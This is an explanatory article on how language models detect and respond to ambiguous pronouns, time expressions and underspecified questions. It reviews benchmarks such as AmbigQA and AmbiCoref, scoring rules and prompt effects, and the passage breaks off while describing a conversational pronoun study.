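# How language models handle ambiguous questions: unclear pronouns, time expressions and disambiguation before answering

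## What makes a question ambiguous

A question is ambiguous when it has two or more possible meanings, or readings, and the context does not show which one is intended. Each reading may have its own answer. Suppose a user has been discussing a helicopter and an owl with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and then asks, "Why can it fly?" The question is grammatical, but "it" could refer to the helicopter or the owl, and nothing the user has written favours either reading. The answer would involve rotor blades or wings, depending on which is meant.

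The example comes from *It Depends* (2025), by Ellinger and Groh, who tested models on conversations like this one. Their version also mentions a drum, which makes no difference because everyone knows that drums can't fly. Without the owl, though, the same four words have only one sensible reading. So whether a question is ambiguous depends on what came before it and on what the listener knows. Philosophers of language often use "ambiguous" more strictly, for a property of the words themselves. In that sense, a sentence can be ambiguous even when everyone is sure what the speaker meant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) points out.

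### Ambiguity, underspecification and vagueness

People call almost any unclear remark ambiguous. Research on questions needs finer terms.

In the strict sense, wording is ambiguous when it has more than one separate meaning. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) gives the example "The bag is on the chair. It is green", in which either the bag or the chair could be green. Time expressions can also be ambiguous. *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLM* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from earlier work in which a couple, in March, plan a wedding for "next December", which could be nine or twenty-one months away.

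An underspecified question omits a detail needed to determine the answer, such as the year or the country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says he will visit "one of my sisters". The phrase has one clear meaning, but his listeners still don't know where he is going. Similarly, "When did he land on the moon?" is underspecified if no astronaut has been mentioned yet, and "Who was the president?" is underspecified without a year.

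A vague expression has no sharp boundary. "Tall" describes a single property, but there is no exact height at which someone becomes tall, and no exact number of days after which an event stops being recent. Pronouns are seldom vague in this way, since "it" either refers to a particular thing or doesn't. The closest case is a loose "they", as in "Why do they keep raising rents?", where it is hard to say who belongs to the group.

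These distinctions matter because each problem needs a different remedy. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) explains that an ambiguous term requires selecting a meaning, while a vague term has a plain meaning that is hard to apply to borderline cases. (Some words pose both problems. "Harmful" may mean physical or emotional harm, and some cases remain borderline even after someone has settled on emotional harm.) *LHAW* (2026), a test of AI agents on long tasks, makes a similar practical distinction between ambiguity and missing information. Each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a different but potentially complete answer, while a request that lacks critical information can't be solved until somebody supplies it.

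Researchers define ambiguity, underspecification and vagueness in different ways. Wildenburg and colleagues treat underspecification as the wider category, so every ambiguous sentence is underspecified, but not every underspecified sentence is ambiguous. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) also include vagueness, as one of four types of underspecification. In the other three, the question lacks a component ("what's the capital?"), contains a name or word with several possible referents ("the Giants", a football or baseball team), or leaves the perspective open (did the First World War "break out" politically or militarily?).

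Their title question shows why one question can get several labels. It leaves open which championship, what counts as rich, and when. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "Leicester City", but the reference answer, which the test counts as correct, was "Manchester City". The Championship is the second division of English football, where Leicester have often played, while Manchester City play in the top division. The model may have answered a different question from the one the test's makers had in mind.

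Some evidence suggests that the distinction between ambiguity and underspecification also appears inside models. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small language models from scratch on recipes and children's stories, after replacing pairs of words with single invented words. "Structalade" replaced the unrelated words "structure" and "marmalade", while "papango" replaced "papaya" and "mango", making it a more general word for either fruit. The models' internal representations of words like "structalade" came to reflect the sense that fit the context, while those of words like "papango" stayed general. The models were tiny and the study looked at single words, so the result is only suggestive about how large chatbots handle whole questions, but it is a reason not to treat ambiguity and underspecification as the same phenomenon.

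### What a pronoun or a date points to

The referent of an expression is the person, thing or time it points to. Coreference resolution means working out which expressions in a text have the same referent, such as which sister "she" refers to in a story about two sisters. A pronoun can be ambiguous even when the text names no one. "Everyone loves his mother" can mean that each person loves his own mother, or that everyone loves one particular man's mother.

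A relative time expression, such as "yesterday" or "five years ago", identifies a date only if the reader knows the reference time, the moment from which to count. "Yesterday" always means the day before the reference time, much as "I" always means the speaker, but the date it refers to changes with the reference time. A reader who finds an undated note that reads "the shop closed yesterday" understands every word but can't tell when the shop closed.

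The time a question refers to can depend on when someone asks it. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Temporal Dimensions in Natural Language Queries* (Lauriola, 2026) formalizes this with α(*q*, *t*), the set of times that question *q* is about when someone asks it at time *t*. For "Who was the president of the USA in 2010?", α is 2010 whatever the value of *t*. "Population Europe during WW2" also has a fixed α, 1939 to 1945, but a system has to know when the war was. For "Weather last week", α depends on *t*, so α(*q*, *t*′) ≠ α(*q*, *t*″) for some moments *t*′ and *t*″. A system has to know today's date to work out which week the question is about, and historical knowledge can't replace that.

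The awkward cases are questions that depend on time but contain no time word. Lauriola observes that "Average salary in HK" means the same as "average salary in HK today", so its answer depends on a reference time that isn't stated. *TRAVELER* (2025), a set of test questions about time, separates vague time words from explicit dates and from expressions that count from the moment of speaking.

### Six kinds of ambiguity

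*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sorts ambiguity in standalone questions by what the question leaves open. Su and Cardie drew up the categories for AmbigQA, a public collection of ambiguous questions with their possible answers.

| Kind | What is open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The date or period | "Who was the president?" The answer depends on the year. |
| Identity | Which bearer of a shared name | "Who is Ben Stone?" Several unrelated characters have that name. |
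| Version | Which form of the same work or thing | "Who played Annie?" The films of 1982, 1999 and 2014 had different actresses. |
| Scope | The level of detail | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" Europe, the Western Front or a single battle would all do. |
| Meaning | How to take the words | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" The user may want a literal translation or the cultural symbol. |
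| Place | The country or region | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" The American and British dates differ. |

A seventh category, "other", covers the rest. Several of these categories are underspecification by the stricter definitions, since a missing year or country is an omitted detail and the words have only one sense. The categories also overlap. "Who was the president?" lacks both a country and a year, and adding a year would identify which *Annie* the user means.

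Pronouns have no row. The closest is identity, but that covers people who share a name, not a helicopter and an owl that "it" could equally refer to. The gap is understandable because the list was made for stand-alone questions, where a pronoun has no earlier conversation to refer to. Results sorted by these six kinds therefore give little information about pronouns.

There are other lists. Tanjim and colleagues compared four earlier taxonomies and found that they sorted even the same question differently. One group of researchers classified "Real name of gwen stacy in amazing spiderman?" as a question with missing details, while another saw a conflict between what the user literally asked and what the user probably meant. Percentages for "types of ambiguity" from different studies are therefore rarely comparable.

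### Why people leave things out

The user could have typed "Why can the owl fly?", but people often use pronouns this way and are usually understood.

People can speak imprecisely because they share what psychologists call common ground, which Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. They argue that two people in a conversation try to keep down the total work they both do until they agree that one has understood the other. Wording a sentence so that nobody could misread it is often more work than saying something rough and letting the listener help. In one exchange they quote, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She hears the end of his question but hasn't yet understood it, and they clear it up in a few syllables. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no.

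Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, turn the idea into an argument from information theory. They measure a listener's uncertainty about the meaning *M* by its entropy,

H[*M*] = −Σ P(*m*) log₂ P(*m*),

where the sum runs over the possible meanings *m* and the result is in bits. In the conversation about a helicopter, an owl and a drum, suppose that "it" is equally likely to mean any of the three. The entropy is log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. Knowing that drums can't fly brings it down to 1 bit, a coin toss between helicopter and owl. Without the owl, the same piece of knowledge would have brought it from 1 bit to 0.

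When the context *C* carries information about the meaning *M*, the remaining uncertainty H[*M*|*C*] is smaller than H[*M*]. An efficient speaker supplies only the information that the context doesn't, since anything more repeats what the listener already has. Efficient language will therefore look ambiguous to anyone who sees it without its context. The pronoun "it", for example, is short but could mean almost anything out of context.

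Piantadosi and colleagues state that the argument holds only if speaker and listener have similar expectations and are equally able to use the context. This condition often fails between a person and a chatbot, because the user knows which year and country they have in mind, while the model has only the text in its input.

The usual signs of a misunderstanding are also weaker. Clark and Brennan note that people treat a fitting reply as evidence that the other side has understood, and a chatbot's fluent answer looks like such a reply. Someone who meant the owl will notice at once if the answer is about rotor blades, but a reader can't tell from the answer that a figure is last year's if it doesn't mention the year.

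### From the question to a response

To handle an ambiguous question well, a model has to detect that it has several readings, use context and common knowledge to rule some of them out, and respond in a way that suits whatever remains. It can fail at any of these steps.

Ambiguity goes undetected when one reading is so prominent that the others are never considered. Some kinds of ambiguity seem easier to overlook than others. When Su and Cardie looked at why ten models from 2023 to 2025 had called a question ambiguous, the models cited shared names more often than people did and scope much less often. A model can also flag too many questions as ambiguous. Almost any question has some far-fetched second reading, and a model that treats all of them as plausible will be tiresome to use.

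A model can rule out too few or too many possible meanings of a question. It rules out too few when it considers something that common knowledge excludes, and too many when it settles on the candidate mentioned last even though another is still plausible. Sometimes better reasoning won't help because the input lacks the deciding fact, as when a user asks about "last week" and the model has no date to count from.

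If a single reading survives, the model should answer. If several do, it has a choice:

- It can hedge, which means answering conditionally: "If you mean the owl, then..."
- It can put a clarifying question to the user, to learn which reading was meant.
- It can cover every reading in one response.
- It can pick a reading, state the assumption, and go on.

The last option is easy to forget. It adds one sentence for the user to read and makes a wrong guess visible. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out long research tasks, counts it separately from asking the user and from showing no sign of having recognised the problem.

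A model can fail at this stage by silently picking one reading or by asking about something the context had already settled. If it tries to cover every reading, it may still leave some out. Tanjim and colleagues give an example of a good answer to "Who has the highest goals in world football?" that names Ali Daei for the men's game and Christine Sinclair for the women's. However, Cristiano Ronaldo had passed Daei's international total in 2021. The writers accounted for the ambiguity between men's and women's football but missed the one about time.

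It is hard to tell from a response alone which step failed. A confident paragraph about owls reads the same whether the model never considered the helicopter, wrongly ruled it out, or recognized both meanings and answered anyway.

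## How the failure is measured

Researchers compare many responses because one rarely shows what went wrong. They compare a model's answers to ambiguous questions with its answers to clear ones, or they change one detail of a question and see whether the answer changes. Both methods need questions labelled as ambiguous or clear and a rule for scoring the answers. Changing the scoring rule can affect the result more than removing the ambiguity does.

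### AmbigQA and its sets of answers

Much of the research uses AmbigQA (2020) or datasets derived from it. AmbigQA contains 14,042 questions from an existing benchmark of real Google searches. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. Where they found several, they wrote a disambiguated question for each answer, editing the original as little as possible. For "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" they wrote one question about the recorded version (Merry Clayton) and one about the song on tour (Lisa Fischer).

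Over half of the questions had more than one answer. *ASQA* (2022), a follow-up project on paragraph-long answers, reports that at least one annotator marked 7,207 of them as ambiguous, and that each of these has between 2 and 46 disambiguated questions.

AmbigQA's own task is to find the whole set of answers, so the score has to penalize both wrong answers and missing ones. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's answers that are valid. Recall, *R*, is the share of the valid answers that the model found. The usual summary is their harmonic mean,

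F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A model that names only Merry Clayton has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, which gives an F1 of 67%. If it names both singers and a third who never sang the song, precision drops to 2/3, recall rises to 1, and F1 is 80%.

In many experiments, however, researchers don't ask the model for the set of answers. They let it reply as a chatbot normally would, often with a single answer, and then have to decide which answers to accept.

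### One response, several scores

Suppose a town has four equally popular museums, and a user asks, "When did the museum open?" The model knows all four opening years. It picks a museum and gives the right year for it. Its score depends on the marking rule, and so would the score of a more careful response:

| Marking rule | Gives one year | Lists all four, with names | Asks which museum |
|---|---|---|---|
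| Must match one reference answer, drawn at random | 25% on average | 100% if lists count, otherwise 0% | 0% |
| May match any valid answer | 100% | 100% if lists count, otherwise 0% | 0% |
| F1 over the set of answers | 40% | 100% | 0% |

If the user had named the museum, the model would have scored 100%. Ambiguity seems to lower the score by 75 points when only one reference answer counts, but not when any valid answer does. The model knew the same facts and gave the same response in both cases, so part of a measured gap can come from the scoring rule.

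Both figures are correct. The model gives the year the user wanted 25% of the time, and a correct year for some museum in the town 100% of the time. The second figure is closer to a test of the model's knowledge.

If a question has *k* equally likely readings, the expected score against a single reference answer is 1/*k*. In practice, the readings are seldom equally likely. If three in four users mean the railway museum, a model that always assumes this reading will satisfy those users, but its score does not reflect this when researchers draw the reference answer at random from a list.

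*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a method for deciding when to ask the user, reports scores under two marking rules. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model from 2025, got 59.1% against one randomly chosen reference answer and 75.6% when any annotated answer counted. Giving it the disambiguated question raised the stricter score to 68.7%. Loosening the marking rule therefore raised the score more (16.5 points) than resolving the ambiguity did (9.6 points).

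About 58.5% of their questions were ambiguous, and each of those had at least two answers. A model that knew every answer but gave only one per question would be right at most half the time on the ambiguous questions, so it could average no more than about 71% overall. A score of 59% is therefore about 12 points below the maximum for a model that gives one answer per question.

Su and Cardie report several scores for the same 575 ambiguous questions. Without retrieved documents, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) got 53.2% on the questions as people had asked them. It got 63.5% under a lenient rule that requires a match for only one reading, and 21.4% under a strict rule that requires a correct answer to every disambiguated version. Its accuracy on 425 clear questions was 68.7%, so the gap between clear and ambiguous questions ranges from about 5 to 47 points, depending on the scoring method.

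GPT-4.1 correctly answered 55.0% of the 2,460 disambiguated versions of Su and Cardie's 575 questions. Pooled averages like this also need careful interpretation, because a question with twenty versions counts ten times as much as a question with two.

### Choosing what to compare

The simplest design compares ambiguous questions with clear questions about other things. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 53.2% on the ambiguous questions and 68.7% on the clear ones. This comparison can show that a model does worse on ambiguous questions, but not that ambiguity is the reason, because the two groups may also differ in difficulty.

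The ambiguous and clear questions probably differ in more than ambiguity. GPT-4.1 scored 55.0% on the disambiguated versions, barely above its score on the ambiguous originals and far below its score on questions that were clear from the start. Annotators who search for every possible reading will find some obscure ones. For example, fewer people know who sang on a tour than who sang on the famous record. Another model in the same study, Qwen2.5-14B, did better on the ambiguous questions (37.9%) than on the clear ones (33.9%), which would be odd if ambiguity were the only difference between them.

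The four benchmarks Huang and colleagues studied had no labels for underspecification, so they used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to classify the questions. On two test sets with existing labels, it was right 71% and 77% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. It flagged 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA, a quiz collection, and 53.4% of those in FRAMES as underspecified. One flagged FRAMES question requires working out which Hungarian composer was born in 1811, what killed his father, and who developed the first effective vaccine against that disease. The classifier flagged it because historians disagree about the father's illness. The question would be hard even if they agreed, so lower accuracy on flagged questions is weak evidence about the effect of underspecification.

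Comparing a question with its disambiguated versions keeps the subject fixed. If accuracy rises, the model had some of the knowledge but was answering a different reading. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret. In the experiment by Baan and colleagues, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%, which they attributed to missing factual knowledge. Ambiguity may still have been a problem for that model, but clarifying the question couldn't supply facts the model didn't have.

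A rewritten question can also hint at the answer while clarifying the intended reading. Huang and colleagues let the rewriting model see the reference answer, so they describe their results as an upper bound. They checked that the rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, but a hint doesn't need to share any. A model given the answer "Manchester City" can replace "the championship" with "the Premier League", while a user's own software, without the answer, would have no basis for making that change.

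*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* starts from complete research requests and removes or obscures one detail at a time, so the full request shows what the user supposedly wanted. Losing one detail lowered the coverage score, which measures how much of the expected content a report contains, for a large proportion of requests. Precise technical terms and limits on scope mattered most. Removing the user's preferences often made no statistically significant difference, and neither kind of edit significantly changed how accurately the reports cited their sources. The agents left out things the user needed, but they didn't invent more. The design can't establish how often real users leave out the same details, because the researchers choose what to remove.

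Using pairs of nearly identical sentences makes the test more controlled. In the conversation about the helicopter and the owl, swapping the owl for a drum leaves "Why can it fly?" with one reading instead of two. A model that responds the same way to both versions isn't using the difference, which is clear even if it explains flight poorly. AmbiCoref, a collection of sentence pairs with ambiguous and clear pronouns, applies this idea on a larger scale. But the pairs are artificial, so a good result doesn't guarantee that a model will notice an ambiguous "it" twenty messages into a real conversation, and a poor result doesn't show how often users would run into the problem.

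Questions about time are easy to edit automatically. A program can delete the year from thousands of questions, or replace it with a phrase such as "two years ago", and keep the original answer as the reference. This takes little effort and isolates one detail, but the edit may change how people would naturally read the question. "What was the population of Venice in 2018?" has a fixed answer. Without "in 2018", many readers would expect the latest figure, but a model that gave it would be marked wrong. Vague words such as "recently" may have no single correct answer, so some researchers instead measure the probabilities a model assigns to different answers.

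### What AmbigQA's labels record

AmbigQA's questions come from Google searches, and nobody asked the searchers what they meant. The labels record which answers annotators found on Wikipedia, so a reading can be listed even if hardly anyone would intend it. Baan and colleagues reviewed the annotations and found several kinds of problems.

Some readings are marginal. For "How long do contestants get to answer on Jeopardy?", the annotators listed 5 seconds for a regular question, 30 seconds for the final round, and 15 seconds for the online test for prospective contestants. If the reference answer is chosen at random from these three, a model that gives the obvious answer will be marked wrong two times out of three.

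Other readings are missing from the reference answers. For a question about when the film of *Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer* was made, the reference answers cover a 1948 short and a 1998 remake but not the well-known 1964 television special. A model that answers "1964" therefore fails even under the generous rule that accepts any listed answer.

Sometimes the different answers give the same fact in more or less detail. The annotators gave both a title and an episode number for the episode of *Smallville* in which Jonathan dies. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) propose a test for such cases: a question is ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta are capitals of different places. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because the Colosseum is in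 Rome, Italy and Europe at once. By this test, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier work had counted as ambiguous are clear. One of them asks about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, for which annotators had listed a peak, a state and a country.

The test also casts doubt on Su and Cardie's scope category, since the possible answers to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" are all true at once. By Lee and colleagues' definition, the models that cited scope less often than people did may sometimes have been right not to cite it.

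Answers also go out of date. AmbigQA still gives 6 February 1952 as the date when "the current queen of England" took the throne, although Elizabeth II died in 2022. Baan and colleagues applied a classifier that flagged about 30% of the questions as time-sensitive. Removing those questions raised accuracy by a few points for every model and left the differences between methods largely unchanged. However, the classifier flagged too many questions, including some with fixed answers, such as who played James Bond in *Licence to Kill*.

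Annotators also disagreed. In the development portion of AmbigQA, which has 2,002 questions and 3,312 annotations, 170 questions were treated as ambiguous by one annotator and as clear by another. At most 1,310 of the questions had a second annotation, so the clash rate among those was at least 13%. Clashes are rare in the training portion, where hardly any questions have a second annotation. Huang and colleagues decided against using AmbigQA's labels for their classifier because annotators had such different thresholds for calling a question underspecified. They used only a few examples they had checked themselves.

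In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the data by hand. Their collection, AmbigQA-HQ, has 100 questions, 96 from AmbigQA and four new. They kept a question only if its original wording supported more than one answer. They kept "When did the Ottoman Empire take over Palestine?" because this happened twice. They rejected a question about when and where the Winter Olympics began, which has two parts but only one reading. They also rejected a question about the first quadruple jump in figure skating, because the annotators had created a second answer by adding the word "woman".

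They then corrected the answers. For a question about when the television drama *The Haves and the Have Nots* started, they removed the broadcast dates of three later episodes. They merged six rewrites of a question about who made "Total Eclipse of the Heart" into two, one for the writer and producer and one for the original singer. They also changed the filming date of the first *Texas Chainsaw Massacre* from 1974 to 1973.

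Tang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, to list every plausible answer to each question. Its average F1 was 46.9% on 1,000 ordinary AmbigQA questions and 68.5% on the 100 questions in AmbigQA-HQ. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference, because the reference sets included only answers that the model could give when it saw the matching disambiguated question. Tang and colleagues blame annotation errors, which probably explain much of the difference, but they picked the AmbigQA-HQ questions by hand, and some of the improvement could come from that selection.

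AmbigQA-HQ is also less useful for studying time expressions. Tang and colleagues rejected "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" because they judged that "latest" has one answer and that the annotators had merely added years. That is reasonable for someone asking today, but a model without access to today's date can't determine which version is the latest, and a dataset that excludes such questions can't be used to measure how such a model handles them.

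Finding the same result on several other collections adds only limited independent evidence. In *CondAmbigQA* (2025), people and language models together write down the condition under which each answer holds, which makes the readings more explicit. However, its 200 questions come from ASQA, which took them from AmbigQA, and its evidence also comes from Wikipedia. Baan and colleagues point out that many popular alternatives have the same origins and problems.

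### Sorting and marking the responses

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a silent guess from one that states its assumption, so researchers also sort responses into types such as plain answers, hedges, clarifying questions and refusals. The choice of types matters a lot.

Baan and colleagues sorted by hand the responses of two small models, OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B, to 33 ambiguous questions. More than 94% were answers, but about half of all responses at least partly specified the reading they answered, with a phrase such as "In the US", and another 24% to 30% gave several answers. Only 15% to 20% answered with no sign of the ambiguity. With a single category for answers, nearly every response would have counted as a failure. The finer scheme may overstate how well the models handled ambiguity, since a model can write "in the US" by default without having detected any other reading.

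Su and Cardie used a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, to check whether each response contained a refusal, a clarifying question or an answer. A response "only answered" if it contained an answer and neither of the others. The scheme has no category for hedging, so "If you mean the owl, then..." would count as only answering.

The judge's labels are also inconsistent. For GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions without retrieved documents, the judge found an answer in 99.5%, a clarifying question in 0.3% and a refusal in none. At least 99.2% should therefore have been labeled "only answered", but the judge gave that label to 91.7%, contradicting the definitions for at least 7% of the responses. Su and Cardie don't report a check against human labels. The finding that clarifying questions were rare probably holds because the numbers are so low, but a difference of a few percentage points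 in "only answered" means little.

The instructions given to a model can also affect how it handles ambiguity. When Baan and colleagues asked for answers of at most one sentence, OLMo2-7B's average response shrank from 150 words to under 14, but its accuracy fell by only two points. The shorter answers often left out context. In one example, the larger OLMo2-13B specified without the limit that a baseball strikeout record was the all-time one for major league pitchers, but its short answer was only that Nolan Ryan held "the MLB record". Tests that require short answers may therefore cause some of the silent guessing they count.

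A common automatic way to check an answer's accuracy is to count the words it shares with the reference answer. This method would give "Leicester City" half marks against "Manchester City", because both contain "City". Baan and colleagues found that word-matching methods made many errors, both accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge instead and instructed it to treat the reference answer as authoritative.

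They checked 30 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found one mistake. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the randomly chosen reading was about who played the girl in the 2003 film. The tested model answered that the boy and girl have no names, which fits a more obvious reading, and the judge accepted this answer against its instructions. One error in 30 is encouraging, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, which would be enough to obscure many of the differences between methods.

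## Pronouns with more than one possible referent

Researchers tested computers on pronouns decades before ChatGPT. In his 1972 doctoral thesis, the computer scientist Terry Winograd discussed the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators, although the grammar stays the same.

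In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test made up of such pairs, known as Winograd schemas. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the test and its results. A program receives one sentence of a pair, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", and has to identify whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A program that ignores the changed word, for instance by always choosing the noun mentioned last, will be right only half the time. At a competition in 2016 no system did much better than that. By November 2019 a system built on a language model had reached 90.1% accuracy on a standard set of 273 sentences.

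Levesque and his colleagues wanted sentences so natural that a reader wouldn't notice the other possible referent. Every question therefore has one right answer, and a program can get full marks without recognising that a pronoun is ambiguous. High scores also don't guarantee that a model handles ordinary pronouns well. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) found that different tests of coreference resolution can rank the same models differently, and that models that score well on standard tests often fail when the context changes slightly.

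AmbiCoref adds the ambiguous cases that the Winograd schemas left out. In one pair, the clear sentence is "Emily told Jessica that she saw Brian", where "she" is Emily, and the ambiguous one is "Emily told Jessica that she bored Brian." One way to explain the difference is that Jessica already knows whether she saw Brian, so Emily is probably talking about herself. But Jessica may not know that she bored him, so Emily could be talking about either of them.

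Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar (2023), in *AMBICOREF*, generated over 96,000 sentences like these from templates. Many differ only in the names used, and there are only a few hundred distinct wordings. They showed 625 of the sentences to three people each. Even on the clear sentences, people chose the intended person only 68% to 92% of the time, depending on the template. On the ambiguous ones, most people were unsure or called the pronoun ambiguous. Yuan and colleagues then tested five older coreference resolution programs. Four produced almost the same output for both kinds of sentence. The fifth changed its output somewhat more, often by switching to the other person.

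### Answering clear sentences and detecting ambiguous ones

Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *CORRECT-DETECT*, tested two chatbot models from 2024, GPT-4o and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B, on 1,930 AmbiCoref sentences, of which 962 were clear and 968 ambiguous. They gave each model every sentence three times. The plain prompt contained only the sentence and a question such as "Who bored Brian?" Five other prompts let the model reply "ambiguous".

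In the table, "correct" is the share of clear sentences for which the model named the right person, and "detected" is the share of ambiguous sentences for which it reported ambiguity or doubt.

| What the prompt adds to the sentence and question | Llama 3.1 70B, correct | Llama 3.1 70B, detected | GPT-4o, correct | GPT-4o, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.33% | 3.72% | 87.70% | 22.86% |
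| An instruction to reply "ambiguous" if the question is | 86.17% | 5.54% | 41.93% | 83.37% |
| "Is there enough context to answer confidently?" | 61.47% | 44.35% | 37.28% | 89.74% |
| "Can the ambiguity here be resolved?" | 63.79% | 24.86% | 5.23% | 99.55% |
| "Do you have any doubt?" | 85.41% | 3.51% | 35.45% | 79.94% |
| Instructions to go through the candidates step by step | 42.90% | 75.17% | 17.08% | 93.31% |

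With the plain prompt, Llama answered almost everything and was usually right about the clear sentences, but it detected hardly any of the ambiguous ones. When the prompt mentioned "the ambiguity here", which presupposes that the sentence is ambiguous, GPT-4o detected 99.55% of the ambiguous sentences but named the right person in only 5.23% of the clear ones. The same wording had much less effect on Llama, which detected only a quarter of the ambiguous sentences.

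Neither score is very informative without the other. Suppose a model replies "ambiguous" to a random share *p* of all sentences and names the right person in all the remaining clear ones. It detects *p* of the ambiguous sentences and gets 1 − *p* of the clear ones right, so its two scores add up to 100% whatever *p* is. A new prompt could change *p* enough to move this model from one end of the table to the other, even though the model can't tell ambiguous sentences from clear ones.

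The sum of the scores is therefore informative. Write *c* for the correct score, *d* for the detection score, and *f* for the share of clear sentences that the model wrongly calls ambiguous. Since *c* can be at most 1 − *f*,

*d* − *f* ≥ *c* + *d* − 1.

The left side is how much more often the model reports ambiguity when the sentence is ambiguous than when it isn't. GPT-4o's best total was 127%, with the prompt about having enough context, so it reported ambiguity at least 27 points more often on ambiguous sentences. With the leading question its total was 105%, so the difference was at least 5 points. Llama's total was 118% with the step-by-step instructions and 94% with the plain prompt, and the lower total is no evidence that it could tell the sentences apart. The prompts mostly changed how readily the models said "ambiguous", and the models' ability to tell the sentences apart was modest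 with every prompt.

Shore and colleagues also tried o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that reasons before answering. With the simple instruction to reply "ambiguous", it got 41.55% correct and 73.17% detected. With the prompt about context, it got 36.04% and 84.47%. For each prompt, the two percentages add up to slightly less than GPT-4o's, so extra reasoning didn't remove the trade-off.

People scored far higher, with 76.77% correct and 78.47% detected (a total of 155%), but these figures come from a different prompt and a looser grading rule. Yuan and colleagues' annotators chose among five replies: definitely one person, probably that person, mostly ambiguous, probably the other person, or definitely the other person. Shore and colleagues counted "probably Emily" as a correct answer when the sentence was clear and as detected ambiguity when it wasn't. An annotator who always replied "probably"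 and guessed well would have scored highly on both measures without distinguishing clear sentences from ambiguous ones.

If only "definitely" counts as committing to an answer, human accuracy on clear sentences drops to 50.94% and the human total drops to 129%, about the same as GPT-4o's best total. Yuan and colleagues had also selected these participants for being the 100 most accurate in a qualifying round.

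The better evidence for a human advantage comes from giving the models the same five options as people. GPT-4o then scored 79.52% on the clear sentences under the looser rule, slightly better than people. Llama scored only 43.07%, largely because it called so many clear sentences "mostly ambiguous". But people were far less certain in their answers to the ambiguous sentences than to the clear ones, while both models' answers differed only a little between the two.

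With the same five-option prompt, the models were less accurate on sentences about women than on sentences about men. Each sentence had two candidates of the same gender, and the female and male versions differed only in gender. On clear sentences, GPT-4o's accuracy was 34.89% for the female versions and 52.31% for the male ones. Llama scored 29.34% and 47.90%, and people scored 49.14% and 52.86%. These scores follow the strict rule, under which "probably Anna" is wrong even if Anna is the right person, so some of the gap could come from the models being less certain about women rather than naming the wrong one.

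Small changes to a question can also affect whether a model treats a pronoun as ambiguous. In *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025) used sentences in which someone attaches an engine to a boxcar and sends "it" to London. "It" could be the engine, the boxcar or the whole train, and earlier experiments suggest that people favour the train. When asked directly whether "it" was ambiguous, two small models, Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, said yes every time. When given a list of referents that ended with "any of the above", the same models almost never chose that option and usually picked the first object mentioned. They correctly called the pronoun unambiguous in 97.7% of simple sentences, so they weren't just saying yes to every direct question.

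The models therefore had some relevant knowledge but didn't use it unless the question drew attention to it. Shore and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, since the usual scoring gives a model credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting doubt, but their experiments didn't test this hypothesis. Success with one kind of ambiguity also doesn't carry over to others. In a small test with 62 pairs of items, the researchers asked whether one sentence followed from another, where some of the sentences had several readings. GPT-4o detected none of the ambiguous sentences, although it had detected 83% of the ambiguous pronouns with the simple instruction to reply "ambiguous".

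### Ambiguous pronouns in conversation

AmbiCoref uses standalone sentences and asks the model only to identify the pronoun's referent. In a chat, the model has to work out the referent in order to answer a different question. Ellinger and Groh tested this with 279 short conversations. The user asks for and receives one sentence about each of two or three things, such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum, then asks one of eight questions, including "Why can it fly?", "Why is it sweet?" and "Why is it made of wood?" The question fits one of two things in 52 conversations and two of three things in the other 227.

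The conversations were in English, with machine translations into Arabic, Chinese, French and Russian. A judge model sorted the responses into answers, hedges, clarifying questions and refusals, and listed the things each response mentioned. Its classifications matched a person's for 98% of 500 English responses.

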